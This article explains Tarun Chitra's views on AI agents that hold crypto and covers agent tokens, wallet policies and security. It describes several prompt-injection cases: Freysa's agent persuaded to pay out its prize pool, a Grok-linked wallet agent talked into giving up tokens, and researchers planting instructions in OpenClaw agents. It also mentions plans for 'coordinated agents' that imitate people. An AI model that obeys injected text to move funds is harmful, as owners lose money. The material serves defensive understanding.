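# Tarun Chitra on AI agents that hold and trade crypto

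## Who Tarun Chitra is and where the comments were made

Tarun Chitra is the founder and chief executive of Gauntlet, a company that manages risk in decentralised finance (DeFi). DeFi consists of lending, trading and similar services that run as programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party operates. He is also a managing partner of Robot Ventures, which invests in crypto start-ups. Since late 2024 he has publicly discussed AI agents that hold and trade cryptocurrency, mostly on the podcast *The Chopping Block*. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

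In late 2024 and early 2025, people were buying tokens associated with particular agents, such as GOAT and the agents on the Virtuals platform, and competing to trick an agent named Freysa out of a prize pool. By 2026, discussion had shifted to general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw, which runs on a user's own computer and performs tasks there.

### Gauntlet, Robot Ventures and the research

Chitra has degrees in mathematics and applied engineering physics from Cornell, according to Blockworks' short biography, *Tarun Chitra*. He worked as a scientific programmer at D. E. Shaw Research and then in high-frequency trading at Vatic Labs before founding Gauntlet in 2018. Gauntlet's first business was stress-testing, in which developers hired it to find the ways an attacker could drain a project's funds (Weiss, 2026, *DeFi veteran Gauntlet raises $125 million from Japanese financial giant SBI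 Holdings*).

Lending is one example of why a DeFi protocol would pay for simulations. Borrowers deposit collateral worth more than the loan, with no loan officer involved. If the collateral's price falls too far, a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that holds or moves funds by fixed rules) lets other traders buy it cheaply and uses the proceeds to repay the lenders. Someone has to decide beforehand how much a borrower may take against each asset and at what price the sale starts. Limits that are too generous leave lenders short in a fast crash, while limits that are too strict deter borrowers. Simulating bad market days in advance helps the protocol choose limits between those extremes.

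Around 2023 and 2024, Gauntlet began moving into what it calls vault curation. Weiss compares a vault to a mutual fund: investors put in digital assets, and the vault follows a strategy meant to earn them a return. Gauntlet judges the risks of those strategies. It says its vaults hold more than $1.8 billion in assets, and its customers include the asset manager Apollo and the crypto exchange Coinbase. In June 2026, the Japanese financial group SBI Holdings invested $125 million in the company. Chitra also founded Aera, a vault system on which Gauntlet now runs some of its strategies. *Jump Crypto and Bain Capital Crypto bet $8 million* (Weiss, 2023) covers Aera's funding.

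Robot Ventures is smaller. Chitra co-leads it with Robert Leshner, the creator of the lending protocol Compound, according to *Robot Ventures*, a profile by F4 Fund, another investment firm. The profile gives 2019 as the founding year, while Weiss's 2023 article gives 2022. Robot Ventures raised $75 million for its fourth fund in August 2024 and usually invests between $100,000 and $5 million at a time. DefiLlama's *Crypto Investments by Robot Ventures*, part of a public database of funding rounds, lists 128 investments, of which 48 are in DeFi and three are labeled AI.

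Chitra also publishes research, with more than 25 peer-reviewed papers by Blockworks' count. His early work examined the economic security of Compound and of Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. CoinDesk's *Tarun Chitra*, a conference biography, credits him with the first peer-reviewed papers on that question. A later paper dealt with auto-deleveraging, an emergency rule on exchanges that offer perpetual futures. These futures are bets on a price, usually made with borrowed money, that have no expiry date. When losing traders cannot cover their losses and the exchange's reserves run out, the exchange closes part of the winning traders' positions to balance the books. Exchanges did this repeatedly on 10 October 2025, crypto's largest day of forced selling. The paper set off a public dispute with Hyperliquid, one of the exchanges, and Unchained's *The Chopping Block* (2025) devoted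 an episode to the dispute, with Chitra as both host and subject.

Chitra studies how automated markets fail when participants try to exploit them. In August 2026 he extended this work to AI with an essay on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. According to F4 Fund's summary, the essay found that the companies running the models strategically manipulate prices, similar to the way some blockchain traders profit by reordering other people's transactions.

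### How an agent moves money on a blockchain

Suppose a user tells an agent to keep 1,000 digital dollars in whichever lending protocol pays the best rate. Turning that instruction into a completed deposit takes five steps.

1. The model proposes an action. After reading the current rates it produces a line of structured text with the name of a tool ("deposit"), the protocol and the amount. The model has no direct contact with the blockchain; text is all it puts out.
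2. Ordinary software turns the text into a transaction, a message that contains the address of the smart contract, the function to run, the amount and the fee. A careful developer also has the software simulate the transaction at this point, or check it against preset limits.
3. The wallet signs the transaction. A wallet is the software and secret key that let their holder move funds on a blockchain. From the key and the exact contents of the message it computes a signature that anyone can check without seeing the key. If someone changes the amount afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
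4. The software sends the signed transaction to the network. The network's computers check the signature and run the smart contract, which moves the funds as its code dictates. Nothing in that process tests whether the deposit was a good idea.
5. The ledger records the result, and usually nobody can reverse it. The issuers of some digital dollars can freeze a balance, and an honest recipient can send money back, but a user cannot count on either.

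*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, contrasts this with an ordinary web request such as looking up the weather. A wrong forecast does little harm and the program can repeat the request, whereas a wrong transaction can mean a permanent loss. A web service also typically issues a key with limited rights, while anyone who has a blockchain key controls the funds. Pending transactions are often visible to everyone, so other traders can see an agent's order and get their own in ahead of it.

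"An agent with a wallet" can mean several arrangements, which differ mostly in who signs the transactions. Algithami's categories range from software that only reads the ledger, to software that drafts a transaction for approval or acts under delegated authority, to software that signs on its own. If an agent signs on its own, an attacker may need only a misleading sentence in something it reads, whereas an attacker who misleads a drafting agent must still get a person to sign.

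None of this requires a bank account. Banks open accounts for people and companies after checking who they are, and software is neither a person nor a company. A blockchain doesn't check who is using it. A program can generate a secret key, which is a very large random number, in a fraction of a second and compute from it an address that can receive funds. The network accepts any valid signature from that key, whether a person or a program produced it. But controlling the key is not the same as legally owning the funds, and most agents still have somebody behind them who set them up, pays for the model and may well have a copy of the key.

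### The Chopping Block

Most of the conversation took place on one show, which Haseeb Qureshi describes on his website page *The Chopping Block* as a weekly argument about crypto among friends. The friends are Qureshi and Tom Schmidt, both of the investment firm Dragonfly, along with Chitra and Leshner. Leshner now runs Superstate, which puts conventional financial assets on blockchains. "We're all investors or founders," Qureshi writes, presenting this as the show's selling point.

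The four make the show with Unchained, the journalist Laura Shin's crypto outlet, which releases it in the same podcast feed as its other programmes. The programmes share one numbering sequence, in which the December 2025 episode on Chitra's paper is number 984. A typical episode covers several news items, often with a guest, who may run the company under discussion. Jansen Teng, chief executive of Virtuals, was a guest on the episode about Virtuals. Not all four appear in every episode, and Blockworks calls Chitra a biweekly contributor.

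### Financial interests

Chitra's largest visible stake in AI agents is through Nous Research, the company behind Hermes, an open-source agent released in February 2026. According to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026), Robot Ventures had already backed Nous before leading a new funding round that summer. Nous announced the $90 million round in October. In *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, Dina (2026) names Nvidia and Microsoft's venture arm among the other investors and cites a reported valuation of $1.5 billion. Nous is also involved in crypto, and an earlier round in April 2025 valued a token it had not yet launched at $1 billion.

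By July 2026 at the latest, Chitra's firm had money in Hermes, a direct competitor of OpenClaw, which the panel had spent part of the year discussing.

Chitra is also a customer, since Gauntlet's in-house agent, Aria, uses Hermes as its runtime, the software that keeps an agent going from one step to the next. *Building Risk-Aware AI Agents for Vault Curation* (He and Chitra, 2026), a post on Gauntlet's site, describes an agent that sorts risk alerts and drafts code. The model has no access to the signing keys, and one or two people must approve any change Aria makes to a live system. The post also proposes using Aera, Chitra's own vault system, to give agents narrow permission to act on a blockchain.

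Two other holdings matter less. Robot Ventures joined an $85 million round for Sentient, an open-source AI platform, in July 2024, before the boom in agent tokens. F4 Fund also lists Ritual in Robot Ventures' portfolio. Fortune (2023) described a company of that name as a cloud-computing service for AI that pools servers from many businesses. But F4 Fund files Ritual under "Food & Beverage", so either the category is a mistake or this is a different company. The listing is therefore weak evidence that Robot Ventures invested in the AI company.

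DefiLlama's entries from July 2024 to October 2026 show no Robot Ventures investment in Virtuals, Freysa or OpenClaw. The database tracks funding rounds, so it would not show tokens bought on the open market.

These interests partly conflict. An investor in Nous gains if people trust agents with more of their work. Gauntlet and Aera, which sell ways to limit risk, gain if people come to believe that an agent with money needs strict limits and professional supervision. A warning from Chitra about reckless agents can therefore help his business even if it is sincere and correct.

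The show's written disclosures give listeners little help with this. Unchained's notes for several episodes end with a "Disclosures" heading, and Unchained's *The Chopping Block Disclosures* is a page of general legal text dated 15 December 2022. It identifies the show's owner as Exuvia, warns that Exuvia acts in its own financial interest when it invests in tokens, and tells readers not to treat the show as investment advice. It doesn't list any host's holdings or mention Robot Ventures, Gauntlet or Dragonfly. The episode notes do give Chitra's job at Robot Ventures beside his name, and a host may still declare a stake aloud during an episode.

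### Whose view is it?

Unchained's show notes list the topics of each episode, but usually not who argued what. So a view counts as Chitra's here only if a recording, a transcript, a post under his name or a direct quotation in the press supports it. The notes alone show only that the panel discussed a subject. A text signed by two people, like the post on Aria, counts as a joint position.

Comments about DAOs, organisations that manage a crypto project by member vote, are an example of what the rule excludes. In its notes for a December 2024 episode, Unchained reports "skepticism" on the panel about whether DAOs deploy funds well. In 2026 Chitra told Weiss that DAOs had turned out to be "kind of inefficient" at managing DeFi assets. He may have been the sceptic in 2024, but it is unclear from the notes, since Qureshi, Leshner and the guest were also on the episode.

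The notes open with a stock line naming all four regulars whether or not they took part. In the Virtuals episode's notes, that line names Leshner, who is missing from the list of hosts underneath. Chitra is on the host lists for the episodes with Casey Caruso, Jansen Teng and Erik Voorhees. For the other two episodes discussed below, the stock line alone would not prove that he was there.

The relevant episodes, with dates as exact as the record allows, are these:

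- December 2024: the episode with Casey Caruso, founder of Topology.
- January 2025: Unchained's episode with Jansen Teng of Virtuals.
- By 3 February 2026: "RWA Perps Go Parabolic, ClawdBot, & Superstate's $82M Raise", the title in Audible's *The Chopping Block* listing. ClawdBot was an earlier name for OpenClaw.
- 2026, month uncertain: Unchained's episode with Erik Voorhees, founder of the AI company Venice.
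- By September 2026: Unchained's episode with threadguy, a streamer who covers crypto markets.

Outside the show, the main items are the post on Aria, dated 21 August 2026, and an interview with Frictionless from the same month.

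## GOAT and Virtuals: tokens attached to AI agents

An agent token is a tradable token tied to a particular AI agent or to software for building agents. *The Chopping Block* discussed these tokens twice during their first boom, with Chitra as a host both times. The 31 October 2024 episode covered GOAT, and the 4 January 2025 episode had Jansen Teng of Virtuals as a guest. Unchained's notes for the two episodes don't attribute arguments to individual speakers, so they don't show whether Chitra was enthusiastic or sceptical about agent tokens that winter. Teng explained his own views in two long interviews from around the same time.

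### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Truth Terminal is a bot that posts on X. The Information describes its maker, Andy Ayrey, as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand who likes to tinker with language models. His earlier project, Infinite Backrooms, had two AI models talk to each other endlessly about the meaning of existence. According to Four Pillars' *Truth of Terminal*, he trained Truth Terminal on those conversations in June 2024, starting from the language model Llama-70B, and gave it an X account. It posted about a mock religion based on "goatse", a vulgar old internet meme, and claimed to be suffering and to need money to escape.

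Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, began joking with the bot in public. In July he sent $50,000 in bitcoin to an address it had given him.

Three months later, on 10 October, the bot posted about something called Goatseus Maximus and promised to keep writing about it until it existed. Several X users replied with the address of a token of that name, GOAT. CoinDesk (2024) reported that somebody else had issued it for less than $2 on Pump.fun, an app for creating memecoins on the Solana blockchain. A memecoin is a token whose price rests on attention and jokes, with no claim on anyone's earnings. In *Truth Terminal*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) describe Andreessen's $50,000 gift as the spark for the bot's ambition to have a token. But they too credit an anonymous developer with making GOAT, which cost too little to require Andreessen's money.

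The bot then promoted the token, writing "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" in one post quoted in The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*. Accounts differ on how this came about. Blockworks raised the possibility that Ayrey had prompted the bot, while The Information reported that he had not. Even if he hadn't, other people had, since a bot that answers posts takes whatever strangers write to it as input. The Defiant reported that traders who had already bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it. A second CoinDesk (2024) report said X users tagged the bot so often that they baited it into touting the coin, apparently without meaning to.

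GOAT's market value was $4,000 at launch and $19 million when The Defiant wrote about it. Two weeks after launch it reached a record of almost $880 million, according to Unchained's *The Backstory of How 3 AI Agents Led to the Rise*. The record came after Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, offered to help the bot. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. If a billion tokens exist and the last one sold for 88 cents, the market value is $880 million, even if buyers have put in only a small part of that sum and could never all sell at that price.

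The bot itself held very little GOAT. When the token was worth a little under $300 million, the bot's public wallet held just over $500,000 in crypto, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* Even if all of that was GOAT, the bot held only about 0.2% of the token's market value. The wallet later held about $1.5 million of GOAT, so Blockworks called the bot probably the first "semi-autonomous robot millionaire". But the bot didn't seem able to trade by itself, and Blockworks thought Ayrey probably traded for it.

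The bot supplied the name, the running joke and the endorsement, but people issued the token, showed it to the bot, bought it and most likely operated the wallet.

### Lasting asset or stagecraft?

Unchained asks in its notes for the 31 October episode, "Are AI-driven coins here to stay, or is it all clever stagecraft?" It also asks whether a charismatic character that talks back makes a better memecoin.

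Attaching a memecoin to a character like Truth Terminal has some advantages. Blockworks argued that AI companies attract a lot of attention but struggle to turn it into revenue, whereas memecoins turn attention into money almost directly. Ayrey, who described himself as "not a crypto person at all", said the coin gave people "an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide". Anyone who held GOAT had a reason to make the bot more famous, because its fame brought in more buyers. Truth Terminal also produced new jokes all day, which the holders of an ordinary memecoin have to do themselves.

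But the same process can run in reverse. Once people tire of the jokes, the price drops and holders lose their reason to spread them. GOAT was three weeks old when the panel met, too new to show whether this would happen. The Defiant mentioned an older coin, TURBO, which launched in May 2023 and was billed as the first memecoin designed and launched by an AI. Seventeen months later, it had a market value of $481 million. This is some evidence that such a coin can outlast its initial publicity, but one coin is weak evidence about the odds for the rest.

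How much of the GOAT story was theatre also depends on whether Ayrey or anyone else was writing the bot's lines, which outsiders could not check. *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, by Nous Research (an AI company that Chitra's firm has backed), names Truth Terminal as an example of a bot that cannot prove its autonomy. Nous's remedy was an agent called TEE_HEE, which runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The credentials for the agent's X account and the key to its wallet stay inside. The chip can also sign a statement of which program it is running, so outsiders can confirm that the program alone controls the account and the wallet.

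A setup like that would have settled the question about Ayrey, but traders could still have influenced the agent, because a sealed program still reads what strangers send it. The January episode returned to the subject, and its topics included using cryptographic proofs to establish trust in agents.

### How Virtuals creates and sells an agent's token

GOAT was an accident, at least on Ayrey's side, but Virtuals made a business of attaching tokens to agents. Teng told the story in Analyse Asia's *Virtuals Protocol and the intersection of Agentic AI & Web3*, an interview whose host, Bernard Leong, disclosed that he advised Virtuals and owned some of its tokens. The company had worked on AI characters for TikTok and the game platform Roblox, and had noticed AI influencers earning $5,000 to $10,000 a month. Teng's team reasoned that if an agent earns money, people can own shares of it. Few adopted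 the underlying technology when the company offered it alone, so the company turned to the demand that already existed in crypto, which Teng described as "people trying to speculate for the upside".

Its launchpad, a site for creating and selling new tokens, opened on 1 November 2024. A creator wrote a goal and a personality for the agent, connected it to an X account and paid 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's own token, worth about $165 at the time. The platform then issued a tradable token for the agent. The agent became a fully autonomous account on X only if its token reached a market value of $629,760. Early buyers were therefore betting on an agent that was not yet fully autonomous, and their purchases could raise the token to that value. The newsletter writer tpan, in *The AI Agent Cambrian Explosion pt. 2*, counted more than 9,000 tokens within about a month.

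On Virtuals, buyers pay for an agent's token in VIRTUAL, not directly in dollars. Each agent's token trades in a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds two tokens and lets people swap one for the other, and the second token is always VIRTUAL. In ChainCatcher's translated interview *Dialogue Virtuals Co-founder* (2025), Teng likened this to exchanging money for Korean won before buying Samsung shares. The arrangement creates demand for VIRTUAL whenever an agent becomes popular.

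It also exposes every agent's token to VIRTUAL's price. Suppose an agent's token costs 0.01 VIRTUAL and VIRTUAL trades at $5, so the token is worth five cents. If VIRTUAL falls to $1, the token falls to one cent, an 80% loss, even though nothing about the agent has changed.

Virtuals takes 1% of every trade in an agent's token and pays it into the agent's wallet, which the developers can draw on to pay for running the model. Teng called taxes on trading the platform's main source of income. Bankless, a crypto podcast, released its interview with him on 24 December. By then, Virtuals had launched about 11,000 agents and collected more than $35 million in fees. If all of that came from the 1% charge, people had traded about $3.5 billion of agent tokens.

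### What a token holder owns

Teng compared agent tokens to stock. A shareholder has a legal claim on whatever remains after the company pays its debts, and on any dividends it declares. Teng described no dividend for token holders. The trading charge goes to the agent's wallet for its upkeep, so a holder gains if the token's price rises and they sell.

He also said that each agent was a small DAO, in which token holders control the wallet, the spending and the agent's future direction. However, he told Bankless that Virtuals limited how much an agent could spend on its own, and that the agent's developers could step in to approve payments to people. The company and the developers therefore had at least some control over the money, however the holders voted. Holding an agent's token also does not necessarily mean owning its technology. AIXBT, the best-known agent on the platform, ran on software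 and data that its own team had built.

These points make the comparison with stock weak, though they don't make the tokens worthless. In late December 2024 the largest Virtuals agent had a market value of nearly $500 million, according to CoinDesk (2024). An influencer earning $10,000 a month, the top of the range Teng mentioned, makes $120,000 a year. Buyers must have been counting on far higher future earnings or on reselling the tokens at a higher price.

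### How AIXBT was said to earn money

AIXBT gathers information from X and other crypto sources and posts about tokens and market events. People can ask it questions, including whether to buy a particular token. Teng compared it to an influencer who promotes tokens, except that software does all the work. He thought it attracted more attention than Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Bankless' *ai16z's Bullish Restructure* put it first among agent tokens with 17% of "mindshare", a measure of online attention. Fartcoin was second with about 10%.

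According to the notes for the January episode, agents like AIXBT earned revenue "through trading, attention, and blockchain commerce". Teng's description of the platform suggests that "trading" here means other people's trades of AIXBT's token, from which the agent's wallet received 1%, rather than profits from AIXBT's own trades. If people traded $10 million of the token in a day, the wallet took in $100,000.

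Money earned this way doesn't measure the quality of AIXBT's market tips. Buyers and sellers both pay the charge, so a day of panic selling can bring in as much as a day of enthusiasm. Revenue falls when people stop trading, even if the agent's posts are just as useful. An agent paid this way earns the most by keeping people excited about its own token, which is a questionable incentive for a source of financial advice.

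In ChainCatcher's text, Teng says that some agents had earned millions, and some even billions. The billions cannot be fee income from the platform, because the whole platform had collected only about $35 million in fees over two months. He may have meant the market value of the agents' tokens, or the translation may be wrong.

Virtuals' own showpiece was Luna, an animated character whose goal was to reach 100,000 followers. Luna once offered $500 for artwork of itself. Seven people painted graffiti and posted videos, and Luna gained about 200 followers, or one for every $2.50. In another demonstration, Luna paid a second agent $1 to generate an image, which Teng thought was very likely the first purchase of its kind. But he said his team had limited Luna's ability to make images so that it would have to buy them. This is a reasonable way to test whether two agents can complete a sale, but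 it is weak evidence that agents need to trade with each other, so "clever stagecraft" seems a fair description here.

### Eliza and the framework boom

By the end of 2024, many buyers had moved on from individual agents to the tools for making them. An agent framework is reusable software that connects a language model to components such as memory, social media accounts and a wallet. The most popular open-source framework was Eliza, from the project ai16z, named as a joke on a16z, Andreessen Horowitz's nickname. The project's token reached a market value of $2.8 billion. VIRTUAL rose by about 10,300% in three months, from under five cents. The Defiant's *AI Token Infrastructure Outperform Agents and Memecoins* distinguished both tokens from earlier ones, which it described as mostly memecoins for specific agents. Other projects were already preparing their own frameworks.

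The ai16z token appeals to buyers who cannot guess which agent will succeed, because it lets them bet on the tools that all of the agents use. But Eliza is free, so a developer can download it, build a profitable agent and never buy the token. Eliza's popularity among developers therefore does not by itself produce income for token holders.

When Bankless asked about open-source rivals, Teng said that frameworks were becoming commodities and that Virtuals did not mind which one a developer used. The Eliza team had itself issued a token through Virtuals. Teng expected his company to profit from the economic side, where agents raise money and trade. But he defended keeping part of Virtuals' own framework, G.A.M.E., closed, arguing that opening it completely might lower the token's value.

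These two positions are hard to reconcile, because keeping a framework closed protects little if frameworks are becoming commodities. Teng's stronger argument is that VIRTUAL profits from trading no matter which framework wins. But that depends on traders staying on Virtuals, and a launchpad is not hard to copy either, since Virtuals' own was much like Pump.fun.

### The January episode and after

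When Teng joined the panel on 4 January, Unchained was describing a "$5 billion Virtuals craze". Bankless put the Virtuals ecosystem at $6.2 billion during the boom, out of $17.5 billion for all agent tokens. One of the panel's topics was the contrast between crypto, which depends on scarcity, and AI, which makes things abundant. Code can make a token scarce by limiting its supply. But a launchpad that charges $165 makes new tokens abundant, and AI makes the agents behind them cheap to produce. A buyer may own a fixed share of one agent while thousands of near-copies compete for the same attention.

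Teng accepted much of this. He told Analyse Asia that developers were copying whatever had already worked, that small investors might become jaded, and that low-value agents were diluting the ecosystem. He responded with a $10 million fund for specialised agents that would be harder to imitate.

The panel also discussed a possible backlash against AI as agents filled Crypto Twitter. Teng's own plans gave people grounds for one, because he listed "coordinated agents" as a promising category. These would succeed the networks of fake accounts that push a story on social media, and he expected them to imitate people so well that platforms could hardly stop them.

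Virtuals outlasted the boom. In 2026 it launched Eastworld Labs, an accelerator for humanoid robots, which Unchained covered in *How Virtuals Protocol Is Bringing AI Agents to the Real World*. The launch fits Teng's earlier view that robots would be harder to copy than posting bots. Virtuals also ran a live test of AI trading agents called Degen Claw, which co-founder Weekee Tiew discussed in Blockworks' *Can AI Actually Trade Crypto?* Neither project shows how people who bought in January 2025 have fared, because a company can stay active while its token loses most of its value. The competition had also changed, and Unchained's 2026 interview with Teng covered whether he saw OpenClaw as a rival.

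## Freysa and OpenClaw: the risk of letting agents control funds

Truth Terminal probably needed a person to move its money, and Virtuals limited what its agents could spend. In November 2024, Freysa's developers instead launched a game in which an AI agent controlled a prize pool and the public paid for chances to persuade it to hand over the money.

### A game about persuading an agent to pay

The developers had instructed the agent never to release the prize pool, and any player who got it to do so would win the money. The first message cost about $10, and each later message cost roughly 0.8% more than the one before. Most of each fee went into the pool. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the price had reached $444.36 when a player persuaded the agent to pay. By then, 195 players had sent 482 messages, and the pool was worth about $45,000.

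The rising fee discouraged casual attempts, but serious ones became more attractive as the pool grew. By the end, sending a $444 message was a reasonable bet for anyone who thought it had more than a 1% chance of working.

Freysa's agent refused 481 of the 482 messages but still lost everything. One failure in 482 might be tolerable in an agent that pays small bills, because a wrong payment would cost little, but this agent could give away the whole pool in one transaction.

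Willison called the game in effect "a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive". Prompt injection means inserting text into an agent's input to make it act against its owner's instructions. It works because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as text, and has to determine which to follow. Willison is sceptical of such contests when the organisers hide the agent's instructions. Freysa's instructions and source code were public, so players could check what they had to overcome.

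*The Chopping Block* discussed the game on 1 December 2024, with Chitra as a host and Casey Caruso as the guest. The topics listed in Unchained's notes include how the attack worked and what it revealed about agents connected to smart contracts. The notes don't include Chitra's views on them.

The same episode covered a private key leak at Pump.Science, a project selling tokens tied to longevity experiments. A thief with a leaked key can sign transactions himself. Freysa's winner didn't need the agent's key because the agent made the payment for him, so protecting its key better would not have saved the pool.

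Freysa's players were competing for money the organisers had deliberately put at risk. In May 2026, someone persuaded an agent outside any such contest to give up its funds. The agent's wallet was linked to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and used software from a company called Bankr. It lost about three billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $180,000. Zealynx, a security firm that sells audits, found no bug in the smart contracts, which had carried out a valid order.

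### What a spending limit can and cannot do

In its January 2025 episode about Virtuals, Unchained lists "policy-based wallets" among the ways to reduce the risk from autonomous agents. These wallets refuse transactions outside preset rules. The agent proposes a transaction, and a separate program checks the amount, the recipient and the type of action against the rules before the transaction is signed. That program doesn't interpret language, so a clever message has no effect on it. If the limit is $500, the wallet will refuse a $10,000 transfer even if an attacker has convinced the agent that an emergency requires it.

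Privy, which makes wallets for agents, advises developers to set rules when they create the wallet, including spending limits, which blockchains the agent may use and restrictions on transactions. Privy has a product to sell, but its advice about timing is sound, because an agent can lose everything before its owner adds a limit.

Suppose an agent holds $10,000 in a wallet with a spending limit of $500 a day. An attacker gains control of the agent, and the owner notices after three daily allowances are gone. The owner loses at most $1,500. Without the limit, the attacker could have taken all $10,000 in the first minute.

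If the allowance resets at midnight, a 72-hour attack can span four calendar dates and cost $2,000. If the owner doesn't notice the attack for 20 days, the limit saves nothing. A limit therefore works best with an alert sent to the owner when the agent starts behaving strangely.

The rule also has to limit losses from trading. If it limits payments to other people but lets the agent trade freely on an approved exchange, an attacker could issue a worthless token there and persuade the agent to buy $10,000 of it. Even without an attacker, an agent can drain the balance by trading too often. If each trade costs 1% and the agent trades its whole balance 100 times, a starting balance of $10,000 falls to about $3,660, even if prices never move.

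Token approvals are another gap. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, a wallet can authorise a smart contract to withdraw tokens from it later. The authorisation moves no money, so a rule that checks only the amount being sent will count it as zero, and the contract can then withdraw the whole balance. A well-designed policy has to detect and limit approvals too.

An agent can also follow sensible rules and still lose money because the platform it chose fails. PYMNTS's *Security Chief Warns of AI’s Outsized Threat to DeFi* cites more than $1.1 billion in losses from DeFi hacks over about a year. The largest loss it mentions is the $293 million theft from Kelp DAO in April 2026. In the fallout, the largest DeFi lending platform shrank by almost $9 billion. A rule allowing deposits only in large, established lenders would not have kept an agent from using that platform.

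In such a crisis, a spending limit can do harm. If it applies to withdrawals, an agent with $10,000 in a failing lender needs 20 days to get the money out. To prevent this, the owner must exempt transfers to an address that only the owner controls before the crisis begins. The agent can then withdraw quickly, and the exemption doesn't help a thief.

### OpenClaw on a user's own computer

Freysa's agent could do little besides hold a conversation and release the prize. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that spread in early 2026, can do most of what its user can do at a computer. People send it instructions through a messaging app and leave it to work. It collected more than 170,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and star projects they like, making it the site's 27th most-starred project. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* reports that some users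 had it trade for them, and describes the software as a security nightmare. In February, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) had already reported similar warnings from security experts.

OpenClaw's broad access makes prompt injection harder to contain. Everyone who wrote to Freysa's agent was openly trying to trick it. An agent that reads its owner's email receives hostile text mixed in with invoices and messages from friends, and it may be able to act on any of it.

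In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers tested six OpenClaw agents that ran from 2 to 17 February. The agents had email, several channels on the chat service Discord, 20 gigabytes of storage and unrestricted use of the command line, which let them run almost anything on a computer. The researchers impersonated the agents' owners, planted malicious instructions and tried the sort of manipulation that works on people. The paper describes ten security vulnerabilities and six cases in which agents behaved safely.

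The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so those counts don't mean that the agents failed ten times out of sixteen. The report is better evidence that the same setup can resist one attack and give in to another, which makes it hard for an owner to know when to trust it. The listed tools did not include a crypto wallet, but an agent with unrestricted command-line access can generally read files on its machine, including any wallet key stored there.

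A key can also leak without any attack. Illia Polosukhin, who founded the blockchain project NEAR and co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, described this risk in Bankless' *Illia Polosukhin* (2026). OpenClaw usually runs on the user's computer, while the model runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Polosukhin said that OpenClaw sends users' secrets to those companies along with everything else, so their logs contain the keys to people's email accounts and notes. He had a reason to stress the problem, because he was promoting IronClaw, his own more private alternative. But anything an agent puts into a request to a remote model, including a wallet key, does leave the computer.

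A leaked key can also defeat a policy-based wallet if the rules sit in software that checks each transaction before signing, because a thief with the complete key can sign elsewhere and skip the check. If a smart contract holds the funds and enforces the rules itself, the limit still applies to the thief. Owners ought to know which arrangement they have, since "a $500 limit" can describe either.

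*The Chopping Block* had discussed OpenClaw by early February, in an episode that used its earlier name, ClawdBot. At the time, Unchained presented it as a coding phenomenon that was changing how people build crypto software. Topics in the later episode with Erik Voorhees included "OpenClaw war stories" and the claim that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is "a philosophical dead end". It is unclear from the notes who made that claim. Anyone who believes it has more reason to want limits that don't depend on the model behaving well.

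### Attackers with AI of their own

Polosukhin was the guest on 27 February 2026, and the subjects included a "dark forest" threat model, a description of who might attack a system and what they can do. Crypto traders borrowed "dark forest" from a novel by Liu Cixin, in which civilisations stay silent because any that reveals itself is destroyed. On Ethereum, automated traders watch pending transactions and exploit any that look profitable. An agent with money is similarly exposed, because strangers can see its balance and message it all day at almost no cost.

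Other subjects that day were AI-written code, newly found software flaws, and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The agenda alone isn't enough to attribute any of these warnings to Chitra. His own views are clearer in a later episode about a theft that didn't involve an AI agent with a wallet.

The victims of the theft were users of ColdCard, a small device that stores bitcoin keys offline. Unchained puts the loss at nearly $100 million. A key is safe only because it is a random number too large to guess, and a one-word change to ColdCard's code five years earlier had introduced a fault in how it generated random numbers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the fault in eight minutes. A freely available model with no internet access took 20 minutes and cost about two dollars.

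At two dollars a search, an attacker could examine 10,000 programs for $20,000. Most searches would find nothing, and turning a flaw into a theft takes further work, but one success like this would pay for all of them. Defenders can run the same searches, but they need to do so first. The panel debated whether AI had "killed open-source security", because any attacker can now use a model to inspect published code. Keeping code secret is an unreliable alternative because it also shuts out honest people who would have reported the flaw.

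Chitra called "maxi devs", developers who accept only Bitcoin, "the RFK of security practices". He presumably meant Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, who is known for rejecting mainstream medical advice on vaccines. If so, he was accusing these developers of ignoring established security practice out of conviction. The same complaint would apply to someone who gives an agent their main wallet because they believe in autonomy.

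In another 2026 episode, with Evgeny Gaevoy of the trading firm Wintermute, the panel discussed how AI-driven attacks were forcing crypto and open-source developers to rethink their security models. These attacks also endanger agents that nobody has tricked, because attackers can exploit flaws in the code of the protocol that holds an agent's deposits.

### Escrow and courts for agents

Escrow and courts for agents also came up in the February episode. In escrow, a buyer's agent pays into a smart contract that releases the money to the seller once the work is done, so the seller can't take the payment and disappear. Deciding whether the work was done properly is difficult because a smart contract can check that a file arrived but can't easily assess the quality of the report inside.

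GenLayer is building a service to make that decision. Unchained's *Transcripts* (2026) describes it as a court system that resolves disputes between AI agents in minutes, for cents, with no human judge. Such a ruling is easy to enforce when the disputed money is already in escrow. It helps little after a theft, because the thief has put nothing into escrow and has no reason to obey. When NEAR Intents, a service for moving assets between blockchains, lost $3.8 million to a bug in 2026, it got the money back after identifying and contacting a suspect.

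An automated judge could have the same weakness as Freysa. If language models read the evidence, a party to the dispute can try to write evidence that manipulates them, so the court needs its own protection against prompt injection.

### Chitra's precautions and the wider debate

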